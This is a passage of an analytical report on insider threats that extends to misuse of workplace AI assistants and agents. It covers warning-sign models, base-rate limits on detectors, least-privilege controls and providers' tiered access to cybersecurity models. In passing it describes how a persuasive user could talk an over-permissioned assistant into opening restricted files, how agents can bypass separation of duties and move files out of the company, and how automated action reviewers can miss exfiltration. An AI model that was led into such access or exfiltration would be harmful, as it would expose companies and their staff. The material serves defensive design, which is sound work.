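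Few people show all four components, and those who do can still leave the path. Shaw and Sellers say that mitigating factors or a successful intervention can take someone off it, but they give few details. In an update, Shaw (2024) lists good management as one such factor and warns against assuming that therapy is another, because some insiders acted while in treatment. The update also adds a final stage of "crime scripts", the planning, recruitment of helpers and efforts at secrecy that come just before the act.

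One of Shaw and Sellers's historical cases is Chelsea Manning, the Army intelligence analyst who gave a huge number of classified documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. They list her predispositions as long-standing psychological problems, an incident in which she pulled a knife on her stepmother, and connections to hackers. The stressors include her parents' divorce, a parent's alcoholism, bullying, lost jobs and trouble in the military. The concerning behaviors include a recommendation during basic training that the Army discharge her, a reprimand for posting a video of the inside of a secure facility, and a violent reaction to performance counseling. The Army's response was to ignore both the recommendation to discharge her and psychological advice not to deploy her. After a demotion and a violent episode, it took away her weapon but did not revoke her access to classified systems. Meanwhile,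 she had offered the material to two news organizations.

The example shows why practitioners like the model, which turns a scattered life history into a story. The detail about the weapon shows a specific mistake by the Army, which was guarding against violence when the danger lay in her computer access. The example also shows how easily someone who already knows the outcome can make a case fit the model. Shaw and Sellers list her demotion and planned discharge as concerning behaviors, although these were the Army's actions. They count gender identity disorder, as psychiatrists then called it, among the predispositions, though it is no reason to expect anyone to leak documents. Their table gives no dates for any of these events, so a reader cannot check whether they happened in the order the model requires.

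Shaw and Sellers call the science of determining security risks an infant one and say that its ability to predict who will do harm is not well established. The model has grown since then, partly because practitioners in training courses suggested additions from their own experience. Shaw now counts mergers, pandemics and conflicts between an employee's social identity and the employer's rules among the stressors. Each addition is reasonable on its own, but it also makes it easier to place an innocent employee somewhere on the path.

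### Ordinary people and mixed loyalties

Shaw and Sellers write that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." The Multiple Approach Paths model (MAP-IT) is based on the opposite premise, that ordinary psychological processes can lead people by several routes to betray an organization.

In this view, an employee is also a citizen, a friend and perhaps a believer in some cause, and these roles can conflict. People who notice that their conduct does not fit their values feel uncomfortable and try to resolve the conflict by changing what they do, changing what they believe or finding a justification. MAP-IT describes three routes. On the unintentional route, people who want to follow the rules take shortcuts and make mistakes. On the ambivalent route, they feel torn between the organization and something else. On the intentional route, they set out to enrich themselves,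 to hurt someone, or to help a person or cause outside the organization. People can switch routes as their circumstances change.

Reality Winner, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked a classified report about Russian interference in the 2016 US election. She had earlier applied unsuccessfully for more fulfilling work abroad and complained that the televisions at her workplace always showed Fox News. An analyst using the critical pathway could record a stressor and a concerning behavior. An analyst using MAP-IT would see an ambivalent employee whose political commitments conflicted with her professional ones, and would ask what her workplace was doing to worsen that conflict.

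The finance and government studies lend some support to MAP-IT, because so many of those insiders seemed normal to their colleagues. That support is limited, since people can hide serious troubles at work. The evidence for the model itself is also weak, because its lists of risk factors are hypotheses drawn from psychological research on other subjects and from famous cases that analysts interpreted afterward. The model also has three routes and allows free movement between them, so it is hard to think of a case that would count against it.

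Even so, MAP-IT is more useful for understanding some of the AI users in the last section. The state security officers who wrote a manual on using Claude were loyal members of their organization, and the staff of the Cambodian romance scam were too, in a sense. The critical pathway better suits someone like the defense manufacturer's administrator, whose decline other people watched.

### Who could see the signs

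Nearly all of these precursors come from workplaces where people saw one another every day. In an organization that deploys an AI system, coworkers may still observe users this way, but the AI logs capture only part of what coworkers can see. A provider that has only the conversations lacks coworkers' observations.

| Precursor | Employer, through managers and colleagues | Deployer, through its AI logs | Provider, through conversations alone |
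|---|---|---|---|
| Predispositions | Partly, from background checks and time spent together | Rarely | Only if the user reveals them |
| Triggering event | Yes, and often it caused the event | Only if the user types about it or someone adds personnel records | Only if the user mentions it |
| Grievance | Often, if colleagues pass it on | Only if typed | Only if typed, with no means of checking it |
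| Lateness, quarrels, discipline | Yes | No | No |
| Other people who know | Sometimes, when they are coworkers | Seldom | Seldom, unless accomplices use the service too |
| Research into methods | Only on company devices, if it keeps records | Yes, on work accounts | Yes, including on personal accounts |
| Rehearsal | When it touches company systems | When it goes through the assistant | Drafts, trial runs and reworded requests |
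| Stated intent | Occasionally, secondhand | If typed | If typed |

AI providers can make almost no use of predispositions. An employer can check references and criminal records. In each of the three studies, between 27% and 31% of the insiders had been arrested before, and Randazzo and colleagues cite their figure as a reason to check people's backgrounds before hiring them. But the studies had no comparison group, so they cannot show how much a past arrest raises the risk. A customer may mention depression or heavy drinking to a chatbot, but that information is private, and millions of harmless people could say the same.

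The employer's greatest advantage over the provider is in spotting triggering events. It decides whom to fire or demote, so it often knows about the event before the employee does. When the battery engineer hands in her notice, the manufacturer can look at what she has been asking the assistant, while the provider may not know she is leaving.

The saboteurs mostly voiced their grievances aloud, which makes them harder to find in text. Shaw, who runs an insider risk company, describes software that searches employees' messages for disgruntlement, measured as anger, blame and a sense of victimization well above the level among peers. A deployer could run something similar on AI logs, but people mostly write to a work assistant about tasks, and a provider would struggle to identify a customer's peers. People may confide in a chatbot more readily than they once complained by email, which would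 make grievances more visible than they were in 2002. The insider studies are too old to show whether they do, and a complaint about a boss would still be weak evidence.

Everyday conduct had brought 80% of the saboteurs to someone's attention. Neither that conduct nor a disciplinary record appears in a conversation with an AI model, so a provider cannot find this information by reading the conversation more closely.

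An AI provider can't reach most of the people who know about a customer's plan. A worried coworker can go to a manager, but a customer's sister who hears about a plan might not know which AI service he uses or whom to contact there. Accomplices are an exception when they use the same service, as the Cambodian scammers did.

Research is the first precursor that the provider may be better placed to see than the employer. One insider in the government study downloaded a logic bomb from the internet. If he had done this at home, his employer might never have known. Someone with the same aim today might ask an AI model to write the code or explain how it works, and if they used a personal account, only the provider would have the request. But security staff, students and novelists ask similar questions, and the provider usually can't tell who is asking.

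Rehearsal can be more revealing because it involves several steps. Insiders in the government study altered parts of records to test whether the system would let them. The battery engineer might similarly ask the assistant for one file from another team's project before she asks for forty. On a public chatbot, users can rehearse without an employer seeing it. A fraudster can have the model play a suspicious bank customer and practice until the story is convincing. A user whose request is refused can reword it ten times, but the provider has all ten versions.

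Stated intent is the strongest of these signs when it appears. In 20% of the sabotage cases, people outside the dispute heard the insider directly threaten harm. Only one insider also made a direct threat to the target. An insider could now make such a threat to a chatbot. Some users are very open with chatbots about their intent, like the scammers who recorded how much they hoped to take from each victim. Others will give an innocent purpose because they know the chatbot would refuse if they gave the real one, so a provider can infer very little from the absence of stated intent.

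Different parties can hold the evidence, as a recent American prosecution shows. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases of government information in February 2025, after a government contractor dismissed him and his twin brother. About a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, he allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear system logs. The Record, citing Bloomberg, identifies the contractor as the software company Opexus and reports that some agencies permanently lost several days of public records requests.

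The employer knew it had just fired him but presumably could not see his question to the AI tool. Whoever ran the tool could see the question but had no obvious way to know about the firing, and system administrators ask the same question for routine reasons. Almost anyone who knew both facts would have been alarmed, but too late to save the Homeland Security database, because prosecutors say he had already deleted it when he asked about covering his tracks.

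## Why warning signs identify few future offenders

Most known saboteurs quarreled, missed work or voiced a grievance before they acted. An employer that searches its staff for these signs cannot conclude from this that the employees who show them are probably dangerous.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. The first premise gives the share of offenders who showed a sign, while the conclusion is about the share of people with the sign who will offend. Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees, two of whom will become saboteurs. If 80% of saboteurs worry or annoy somebody beforehand, as in the sabotage study, and 10% of harmless employees do so in a typical year, one or two saboteurs and about 1,000 harmless employees would show the sign. The 10% is a guess because the study included no harmless people.

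Researchers and companies have nonetheless built tools based on past cases. Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues (2010) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed a model that assesses employees on signs drawn from case studies and earlier research. They noted that in many insider crimes, managers and coworkers had noticed the offender's stress or disgruntlement but nobody reported it. If managers had reported every stressed or disgruntled employee, they would also have reported a great many who never harmed anyone. More recently, the contractors GDIT and Everfox announced a product that uses automated language analysis to apply the critical pathway, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

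### What the case studies leave out

The Secret Service and CERT researchers chose cases in which an insider had already committed an offense, which is a reasonable way to study something rare. Medical researchers do the same when they ask lung cancer patients whether they smoked, but they also ask similar people who don't have lung cancer. The insider studies had no such comparison group.

Studies of past cases also include only the saboteurs who were discovered, which can make a warning sign look more common than it is. In a hypothetical group of 100 saboteurs, half are quarrelsome and half are quiet. Employers catch 80% of the quarrelsome ones, because colleagues suspect them at once, but only 20% of the quiet ones. Researchers would then have 40 quarrelsome saboteurs and 10 quiet ones to study, and would report that 80% of saboteurs were quarrelsome when the true figure was 50%.

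Memory can distort the figures further, because the researchers relied partly on interviews held after the damage. A manager who knows that a former administrator destroyed the company's software will remember arguing with that person, but may have forgotten equally bitter arguments with someone who later retired without doing any harm.

These problems probably make the signs look more common among offenders than they are. Better studies would correct that, but employers still couldn't infer from the signs that someone is likely to offend, because harmless people vastly outnumber offenders in almost any workforce.

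### How many alerts are right

An employer needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged users who are misusers. The employer can use Bayes' rule to calculate it from the base rate, the detection rate (the share of misusers whom a detector flags) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless users whom it flags).

Write M for "this user is a misuser" and A for "the detector raises an alert about this user". P(A | M) is the probability of an alert given that the user is a misuser, which is the detection rate. P(M | A) is the probability that the user is a misuser given an alert, which is the positive predictive value. There are two ways to calculate the probability that both things are true of the same user:

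P(M and A) = P(M) × P(A | M)

P(M and A) = P(A) × P(M | A)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and dividing by P(A) gives Bayes' rule:

P(M | A) = P(M) × P(A | M) / P(A)

An alert can concern either a misuser or a harmless user, so P(A) has two parts:

P(A) = P(M) × P(A | M) + P(not M) × P(A | not M)

The last term, P(A | not M), is the false positive rate.

Suppose the battery manufacturer has 10,000 employees and two of them are misusing its AI assistant, a base rate of 0.02%. Its detector catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it produces 1.8 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 1.8%.

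This detector classifies 99% of the employees correctly, so a vendor could truthfully call it 99% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.98% accurate.

All of these inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on some of them.

| Firm of 10,000 employees | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 misusers, 90% detection, 1% false positives | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
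| Same, but the detector catches every misuser | 2 | 100 | 2.0% |
| Same as the first row, but 5% false positives | 1.8 | 500 | 0.4% |
| Same as the first row, but 0.1% false positives | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |
| Same as the first row, but 20 misusers | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 20 misusers, 90% detection, 0.1% false positives | 18 | 10 | 64% |

Catching every misuser barely raises the share of flagged people who are misusers. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth raises that share about as much as having ten times as many misusers would. An employer can try to improve its detector, but it doesn't control the base rate of misuse and usually doesn't know it. The base rate also depends on the kind of harm. PERSEREC (2023), the Defense Department's research center for personnel security, describes the gravest insider acts as rare and by far the least frequent kind of harm insiders cause. A detector for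 careless handling of files would have many more real cases to find than a detector for sabotage.

### Intrusion alarms and lie detectors

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI assistants existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small office network with a couple of dozen users, whose computers log a million records a day. If there were two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, 20 of the million records would contain evidence of an attack. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, or about ten false alarms a day, for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it caught only 70% of them, 58% of its alarms would be right. With 1,000 false alarms a day, about 2% of its alarms would be right even if it caught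 all 20.

Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms. A security officer who keeps finding nothing soon learns to ignore the alarms, including the correct ones. Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were rough assumptions. When applied to insiders, they favor the detector, because few employers would expect two attacks a day from a couple of dozen staff.

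Testing people with a polygraph, or lie detector, raises the same difficulty. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council report, compares two uses of a hypothetical test that catches half of all liars. Among criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81% of those who fail are lying. Among employees, of whom one in 1,000 is lying about a serious security matter, only 0.4% of those who fail are lying. A detective and a personnel officer could therefore accurately report opposite experiences with the same test.

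Making such a test stricter catches more violators but also fails more loyal employees. The committee considered a group of 10,000 employees, 20 of them serious violators, and a test more accurate than it expected any polygraph to be in practice. If the test were strict enough to catch 16 of the 20, it would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. A lenient setting would pass most of those employees, but it would also miss most of the violators. Serious violators may be much rarer than in this example, since the committee counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history.

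Wrongly suspecting people and wrongly clearing them can both do damage. The committee cites an earlier commission's account of the CIA, which at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The agency had in practice suspended the officers involved, some of them for years, and morale suffered badly. The committee also worried about people who pass, because officials in several agencies seemed to believe that passing cleared a person of suspicion. When nearly everyone is innocent and nearly everyone passes, passing reveals very little. Likewise, an employee the battery manufacturer's detector doesn't flag is almost certainly harmless, but nearly all employees are harmless anyway, so the result adds little information.

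### A billion users and a second review

A public AI service has a far larger population to search. Suppose it has a billion users and one in a million, or 1,000 people, is planning violence. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other users would produce 900 true alerts and about a million false ones, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be correct.

Before reporting anyone to the police, the service might add a second stage, such as trained reviewers who read more of each flagged user's conversations. If the reviewers keep 95% of the real planners who reach them and 1% of the harmless users, 855 planners and about 10,000 harmless people remain, so about 8% of the remaining cases are real. The two stages together would miss 145 planners. At five minutes per review, reading a million cases would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 people.

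The 8% is correct only if the two stages make unrelated mistakes. The National Research Council committee sets the same requirement for any series of screening tests, and it's hard to meet when both stages look at the same text. A novelist's realistic murder plot may fool the reviewers for the same reason it fooled the detector. If the reviewers wrongly kept 10% of the first stage's false alerts, they would pass on about 100,000 harmless people, and fewer than 1% of the cases they passed on would be real. A second stage is more useful when it uses different information, such as a report from someone who knows the user.

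The base rate matters just as much here. If one user in 100,000 were planning violence, about 46% of the cases left after the original second stage would be real, but the share would fall below 1% if the rate were one in ten million. Nobody has measured this rate, and it depends on what counts as planning and over what period.

A false positive rate also needs a unit to be meaningful. Axelsson counted alarms per log record, while the examples here count them per person. If the 0.1% applied to each conversation, and a typical user had 100 conversations a year with independent errors, the detector would flag about 9.5% of harmless users at least once that year, or 95 million people instead of one million.

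### Attempts to validate the signs

The calculations so far assume a detector with known error rates. For the warning signs in the critical pathway, those rates are mostly unknown.

The Defense Department asked PERSEREC whether it should give psychological tests to most or all applicants to find people with the predispositions that the pathway describes. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) bases its answer on a review of the unclassified literature and interviews with nine experts, eight of them clinical psychologists. PERSEREC's director, Eric Lang, wrote in the preface that the pathway is a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model, which makes it less useful to policymakers.

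Baweja and colleagues found no single accepted profile of an insider attacker. Some relevant traits, such as introversion and narcissism, are so common that using them to predict attacks would flag many harmless people. Nobody has established what level of a trait, or which combination of traits, should cause concern. Applicants also have an incentive to look good, and the research Baweja and colleagues reviewed suggests that between 24% and 50% of them deliberately distort their answers to personality questions. One security-focused alternative relies on a clinician's judgment instead of the applicant's own answers, but it takes at least three hours per person, or at least 30,000 hours for 10,000 employees.

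All nine experts favored testing more applicants than the department did at the time, but none favored testing everyone. Baweja and colleagues recommended starting with the highest-risk posts, using an initial assessment to choose a smaller group for fuller evaluation, and testing current employees when coworkers or supervisors report a concern. They also warned that wider screening could hurt morale and increase the stigma around mental illness, leading people to avoid treatment.

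Their advice is more cautious than some of their language. They call the evidence that predispositions matter "solid", but much of it comes from case studies that they acknowledge cannot show how strong the association is or whether it holds more widely. They also argue that screening costs less than an attack by someone the department failed to screen, but this holds only if screening would have identified the attacker and the department would then have acted sensibly.

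In 2022 the pathway's developers wrote that validating it would still require at least three groups: people with no history of insider acts, people whom investigators had suspected and then cleared, and people whom the authorities had prosecuted. Researchers would also have to score employees repeatedly and wait to see who did harm. The developers reported average scores from a pilot study of 14.8 for employees in good standing, 27.0 for people referred for investigation and 51.7 for known offenders from past cases. The order is encouraging, but the averages don't show how many harmless employees scored as high as the offenders. The offenders' scores could also be inflated if the people scoring the old cases knew how they had ended.

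A full report was to follow. Two years later, Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* described scoring tools based on the pathway but cited neither that report nor any other test of the scores against later behavior. Different analysts give the same person similar scores on the longer tool, and the shorter tool's scores correlate closely with the longer one's, but both tools could still be wrong about who will do harm. Shaw also refers to "controlled research" linking personality disorders to insider risk, but the two items cited by name are a 2013 talk and an unpublished 2014 manuscript. The article calls its newer additions to the model "useful hypotheses", which is a fair description.

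Shaw had earlier helped run one of the few studies with comparison groups. In *How often is Employee Anger an Insider Risk I*, Shaw, Payri and colleagues (2013) created two scales, one for negative feeling in messages and one for signs of insider risk, and applied both to 994 randomly chosen emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They found some negative feeling in 222 emails, or 22%. Only 36 of those also contained any sign of insider risk, and only two scored high for it. They concluded that searching for insiders by negative feeling alone would produce a "very high, built-in, false positive rate".

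Writings by ten real insiders averaged 17.9 on the insider-risk scale, compared with 0.07 for random Enron emails. But emails from disgruntled Enron employees averaged 26.8, and posts by depressed people in online chats averaged 25.7. A departing Goldman Sachs executive's newspaper article attacking the bank scored 46, higher than any group's average. The samples were small and their scores varied widely, so they don't prove that insiders sound calmer than other unhappy people. They suggest that the scale is much better at separating unhappy writing from ordinary office email than at separating insiders from other unhappy people. *Sentiment Analysis Research*, by MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs government research centers, also notes that mature insider threat programs find general disgruntlement not specific enough to be useful.

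An experiment can avoid some of the problems of case studies by comparing insiders with their coworkers. In *Detecting insider threats through language change* (2013), researchers secretly offered a quarter of the participants an incentive to pass information to an outsider. These insiders' emails became more self-focused and more negative than their coworkers' emails, and echoed their teammates' language less over time. But because the researchers had created the insiders, the experiment shows how betraying a team may change someone's writing, rather than who is likely to betray one. The base rate of 25% was also far higher than in the real firm. At that rate, the battery manufacturer's detector would be right in about 97% of its alerts, instead of under 2%.

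### What the signs can still do

Although the detector in the first example is a poor basis for accusing anyone, it is still a good way to decide whose logs to read first. An alert raises the probability that an employee is a misuser from one in 5,000 to about one in 57. If the security team has time to look closely at about 100 people, it would find an average of 0.02 misusers by choosing them at random and 1.8 by choosing the flagged employees. The pathway could be useful in the same way if its scores do better than chance, which the pilot results suggest but don't establish.

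An operator can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. If the manufacturer acted only after two independent alerts about the same person, it would expect 1.6 true cases and one false one. But two alerts about one person are seldom independent. An engineer who has just joined a project may trigger the same alert every week for the same innocent reason. Waiting also gives a real thief time to take more files.

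A response to a warning sign can help the employee even when the suspicion is wrong. Debt, bereavement and a bitter dispute with a manager are good reasons to offer someone support, whether or not that person would ever harm the company. A hundred unnecessary offers of a conversation do much less harm than a hundred unnecessary suspensions, so an employer can tolerate many more false alerts when its response is mild. The offer has to be genuine, because employees who suspect that a counselor reports to the security team will stop talking to the counselor.

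Warning signs work best in small groups where misuse is more common. Suppose 200 of the manufacturer's 10,000 employees can export complete cell designs, and both misusers are among them. Using the same detector on only those 200 would produce, on average, 1.8 true alerts and about two false ones, so about 48% of its alerts would be right.

Choosing a smaller group does not by itself make each alert more likely to be right. In correcting a government commission, the National Research Council committee explained that testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives but doesn't make any particular positive result more reliable. If the 200 were no more likely than anyone else to misuse their access, fewer than 2% of the alerts about them would be right, as before. If one of the firm's two misusers were in the group, about 31% of the alerts would be right, but the detector would never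 examine the other misuser.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the US Energy Department cut the number of employees subject to polygraph screening from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, aiming to test only those in the most sensitive positions. These employees may be no more likely than their colleagues to become spies, but they could do more damage if they did. That can justify closer scrutiny even when most alerts are still false.

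People with unusual access also tend to do unusual things for good reasons. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the manufacturer's 200 designers instead of 1%, the share of correct alerts would fall from 48% to 15%. An AI provider would face the same problem with a program for vetted biologists. The group is small and its access is dangerous, but a detector that looks for questions about toxins would often flag honest toxicologists.

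## Limiting what each user can do

The saboteurs in the 2005 study by Keeney and colleagues needed access to their employers' systems as well as a grievance. Employers had made 57% of them system administrators when hiring them, and had given another 33% other privileged access. When they attacked, only 43% still had authorized access. Another 26% got in after leaving because nobody had removed their access, and 31% got in even though the employer had disabled theirs.

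Limiting access doesn't require predicting which individuals will do harm, so it avoids the many false alarms that a detector raises when misuse is rare. For example, if only one departing employee in 5,000 would ever come back to do damage, a company can keep that person out by closing every employee's account on their last day, without working out who is angry.

The rarity of misuse still matters, because limits take up honest people's time. If a new rule took two minutes a week from each of the battery manufacturer's 10,000 employees, they would lose about 333 hours a week in total to hinder two misusers. If the rule covered only complete cell designs, which 200 people can export, the total would fall below seven hours. An employer does better to apply limits to the files whose loss would harm it most than to the people it trusts least.

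The study includes only insiders who went ahead with an attack, so it can't show how many attacks such limits prevent. But it does show how removing only some of a person's access can fail. One company disabled an administrator's account as soon as it fired him, but left his remote connection open and kept the same master password. He took the system down for three days. Of the 26 employers with available information, 65% had not changed shared passwords when somebody left. A third of all the insiders used another person's username and password, and a fifth used an account they had secretly created.

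### Older controls, applied to AI

Least privilege matters even against unskilled insiders. In 61% of the sabotage cases, the insider used only simple methods, such as ordinary commands. Keeney and colleagues recommended finer limits on what each role could do. Limits on an AI tool have to cover more than files. A deployer can also restrict which other programs the tool operates, how many records it returns at once and which subjects the model will help with.

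Separation of duties means giving different people different parts of a task, so that nobody can complete it alone. One organization in the study let the lead developer of a critical program keep the only copy of its source code. After a demotion he wiped his laptop, and his employer could not update the program for several months. AI agents can undo this control. If one clerk enters invoices and another pays them, but both use an agent with permission to do both jobs, either clerk may be able to get a false invoice paid.

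Two-person approval requires a second person to agree to a single action, such as deleting a database. Keeney and colleagues recommended it for administrators because planting malicious code would then take at least two people. It is weaker when the second person is frightened or complicit. The defense manufacturer's administrator got the backup tapes by bullying a coworker, and many of the fraudsters in the companion studies had accomplices. For AI agents, the approver has to be a human who looks at the action itself, because an agent logged in as the approver could approve the action without a second person agreeing to it.

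Temporary access expires without anyone having to remember to revoke it. An engineer who needs a neighboring project's results for a comparison might get them for two weeks. For people who leave, the safeguard is to remove their access promptly. AI adds items to that checklist: the software keys an employee created, the assistant's connections to outside services, and any agents still running on a schedule. Timing also matters. Prosecutors say that Muneeb Akhter deleted government databases after his dismissal, so some way into them was evidently still open. But removing access promptly would not stop the battery engineer, who takes what she wants before she hands in her notice.

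Hospitals can't restrict access as tightly as a manufacturer can, because an unconscious patient may arrive on any ward. Many let clinicians "break the glass", which means that a doctor without permission to open a record can open it anyway by giving a reason, and the hospital later checks whether the reason was true. If nobody checks, the override does little to prevent misuse. When the hospital adds an AI assistant, an override should open one patient's record for a short time, and the assistant should not be able to search every record the doctor has ever unlocked.

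Emergency override is a poor fit for dangerous knowledge. A hospital can discipline a doctor who used it to look up a neighbor's records, and the harm usually stops at one patient. An AI provider has no comparable remedy if it later discovers that it gave someone working instructions for a toxin.

### Files that nobody would have found

Workplace assistants often search with the permissions of whoever is asking. Suppose someone at the battery manufacturer saved a spreadsheet of salaries in a shared folder called "Misc Q3" in 2019 and left it open to all staff. Nobody has read it since, because nobody knew it was there. Then an engineer asks the assistant whether her pay is fair, and it finds the spreadsheet and answers with her colleagues' salaries.

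The assistant has followed the permissions exactly, and the engineer has done nothing wrong. The company had been relying on the file being hard to find, probably without realizing it. A malicious employee could ask the assistant which documents mention passwords, planned layoffs or a particular colleague's illness.

Giving the assistant its own broad access and instructing it to be discreet would be worse, since a persuasive user could then talk it into opening files that the user has no right to see. A safer design takes the overlap of three sets of files (the symbol ∩ means "and also in"):

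files the assistant can open = files the user may open ∩ files the company has approved for AI search ∩ files the task needs

The salary spreadsheet fails the second condition even while its permissions are wrong. This gives the company time to correct them, which it should still do because the old search box can also find the file. The company also has to watch where the answers go. If the engineer saves a summary of restricted test results in a folder shared by 300 people, all of them can read it.

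Agents create a further problem because many permissions are safe only at human speed. If a person takes three minutes to find, open and copy a file, 4,000 files take 200 hours, or five working weeks. An agent might do it in an afternoon. If the agent can also send email, a user can have all 4,000 files sent to an outside address with one instruction. The company had granted each of those permissions separately, assuming that an employee would tire before copying that many files.

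### One engineer, three tools

Suppose the battery engineer's job is to compare test results for one type of cell and book further tests with outside laboratories. The limits in the table are examples, and a real company would adjust the numbers to its own work.

| | Search tool | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Lists files that match her words | Reads files and writes an answer | Books tests and sends the laboratory what it needs |
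| What it can read | Files from her own projects | The same, except personnel and legal folders | Only the files for the test it is booking |
| What it can change | Nothing | Drafts in her own folder | Bookings, and messages to laboratories the company already uses |
| Limit on quantity | None | 50 source files a day | Ten files and one laboratory per booking |
| What needs approval | Files from another project, by that project's lead | The same | A new recipient, by her project lead; a payment, by the purchasing department |
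| When access ends | When she leaves the project | When she leaves the project | When the booking is complete |

Under these rules, the engineer can still steal a lot. She took about 40 files over three weeks, so a limit of 50 a day would not have stopped her. She needs the test results from her own project to do her job, and permissions can't let her read them for work while preventing her from reading them for a competitor. But if the list of suppliers belongs to another team, she would have to ask for it and give a reason. She also couldn't tell the agent to send the results to her new employer without her project lead seeing the address.

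A project lead who gets 60 approval requests a day will soon approve them unread, so routine bookings with known laboratories should go through without approval. Software can do some of the checking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) encourages the company's cybersecurity customers to stop giving its coding agent, Codex, full access. It recommends a mode in which an automated reviewer checks actions that need elevated permissions and can block those that look destructive. That would help prevent the agent from deleting a database, but the manufacturer would have to customize the reviewer's rules to cover outgoing files, because emailing a file to a competitor isn't destructive.

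### Trusted access to dangerous capabilities

Providers of public AI services can limit capabilities in a similar way, by reserving the most dangerous ones for users they have vetted. They need to know who is asking because a defender and an attacker can make the same request in the same words. In April 2026, Anthropic gave 11 outside partners and more than 40 other organizations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release.

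OpenAI and Anthropic now sort cybersecurity customers into tiers. OpenAI calls its program Daybreak, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced a single level of access with three in October. Much of the restricted work is penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Who can apply | What applicants must show | What it unlocks |
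|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key | Fewer refusals from some general models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Stronger verification, with separate approval | Specialized cybersecurity models, for penetration testing and writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Photo ID, business details for an organization, and a description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether flaws are real |
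| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Evidence of a genuine testing team, and a statement that background checks and other controls are in place | Penetration testing and writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | An in-depth review that involves the US government | Testing of power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks |

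The gaps between access tiers can vary widely in size. In August, OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing login checks. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Most of the risk in these programs therefore comes from organizations in the upper tier. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a stronger model that requires an additional approval.

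Several of the conditions are familiar from insider security. Daybreak is off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on for particular users or projects. Anthropic tells customers to treat each grant as privileged access and requires them to replace software keys at least every seven days. If an organization exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. On Anthropic's Team plan, however, Defense Access applies to every user, including people who do no security work, such as accountants.

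Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor how customers use the access they grant. Anthropic keeps customers' data to look for misuse, and by default its staff can review conversations that its software has flagged. But organizations that already have an exemption from data retention on its most capable models can use the program internally without Anthropic storing their conversations, which removes much of the evidence that a later investigation would need. Daybreak approval does not by itself exempt an OpenAI customer from data retention.

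Biology programs are more restrictive. OpenAI reserves its specialized life-sciences model for approved users, and its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says a subscription isn't enough to get access. At launch, organizations had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and keep the model in a secure environment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said in August that the company's Fable models would keep blocking professional biology questions while it built an access program with the US government. The program had just enrolled its first participants. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't relax Anthropic's biology safeguards.

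### What verification leaves open

A passport can confirm who someone is, and an employer can confirm what they do for a living, but neither can show what they will want next year. The saboteurs had also passed a kind of vetting, since their employers had hired them and given most of them privileged access. A criminal record check would have found nothing on most of them, because they had never been arrested.

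ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and that the company cut off every user because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Its cybersecurity customers lost access too, though they had done nothing wrong. Nationality ought to be easier to establish than most other facts about a user.

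Verification can still reduce risk a great deal. Suppose that 1,000 of a service's million users want to break into other people's systems, and that a trusted-access program admits 50,000 people, of whom one in 10,000 wants to do so. Compared with unlocking the model for everyone, the program cuts the number of would-be attackers who have it from 1,000 to five. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic that some attackers would get in, and they would have a much more useful tool than those kept out. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

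The extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties from two victims shows how someone who intends misuse might be approved. Both companies' lower tiers accept individuals, and Anthropic specifically invites bug bounty hunters. An applicant with two real bounty payments and a valid passport would look promising. The stated rules forbid extortion, but the applicant would be unlikely to disclose it.

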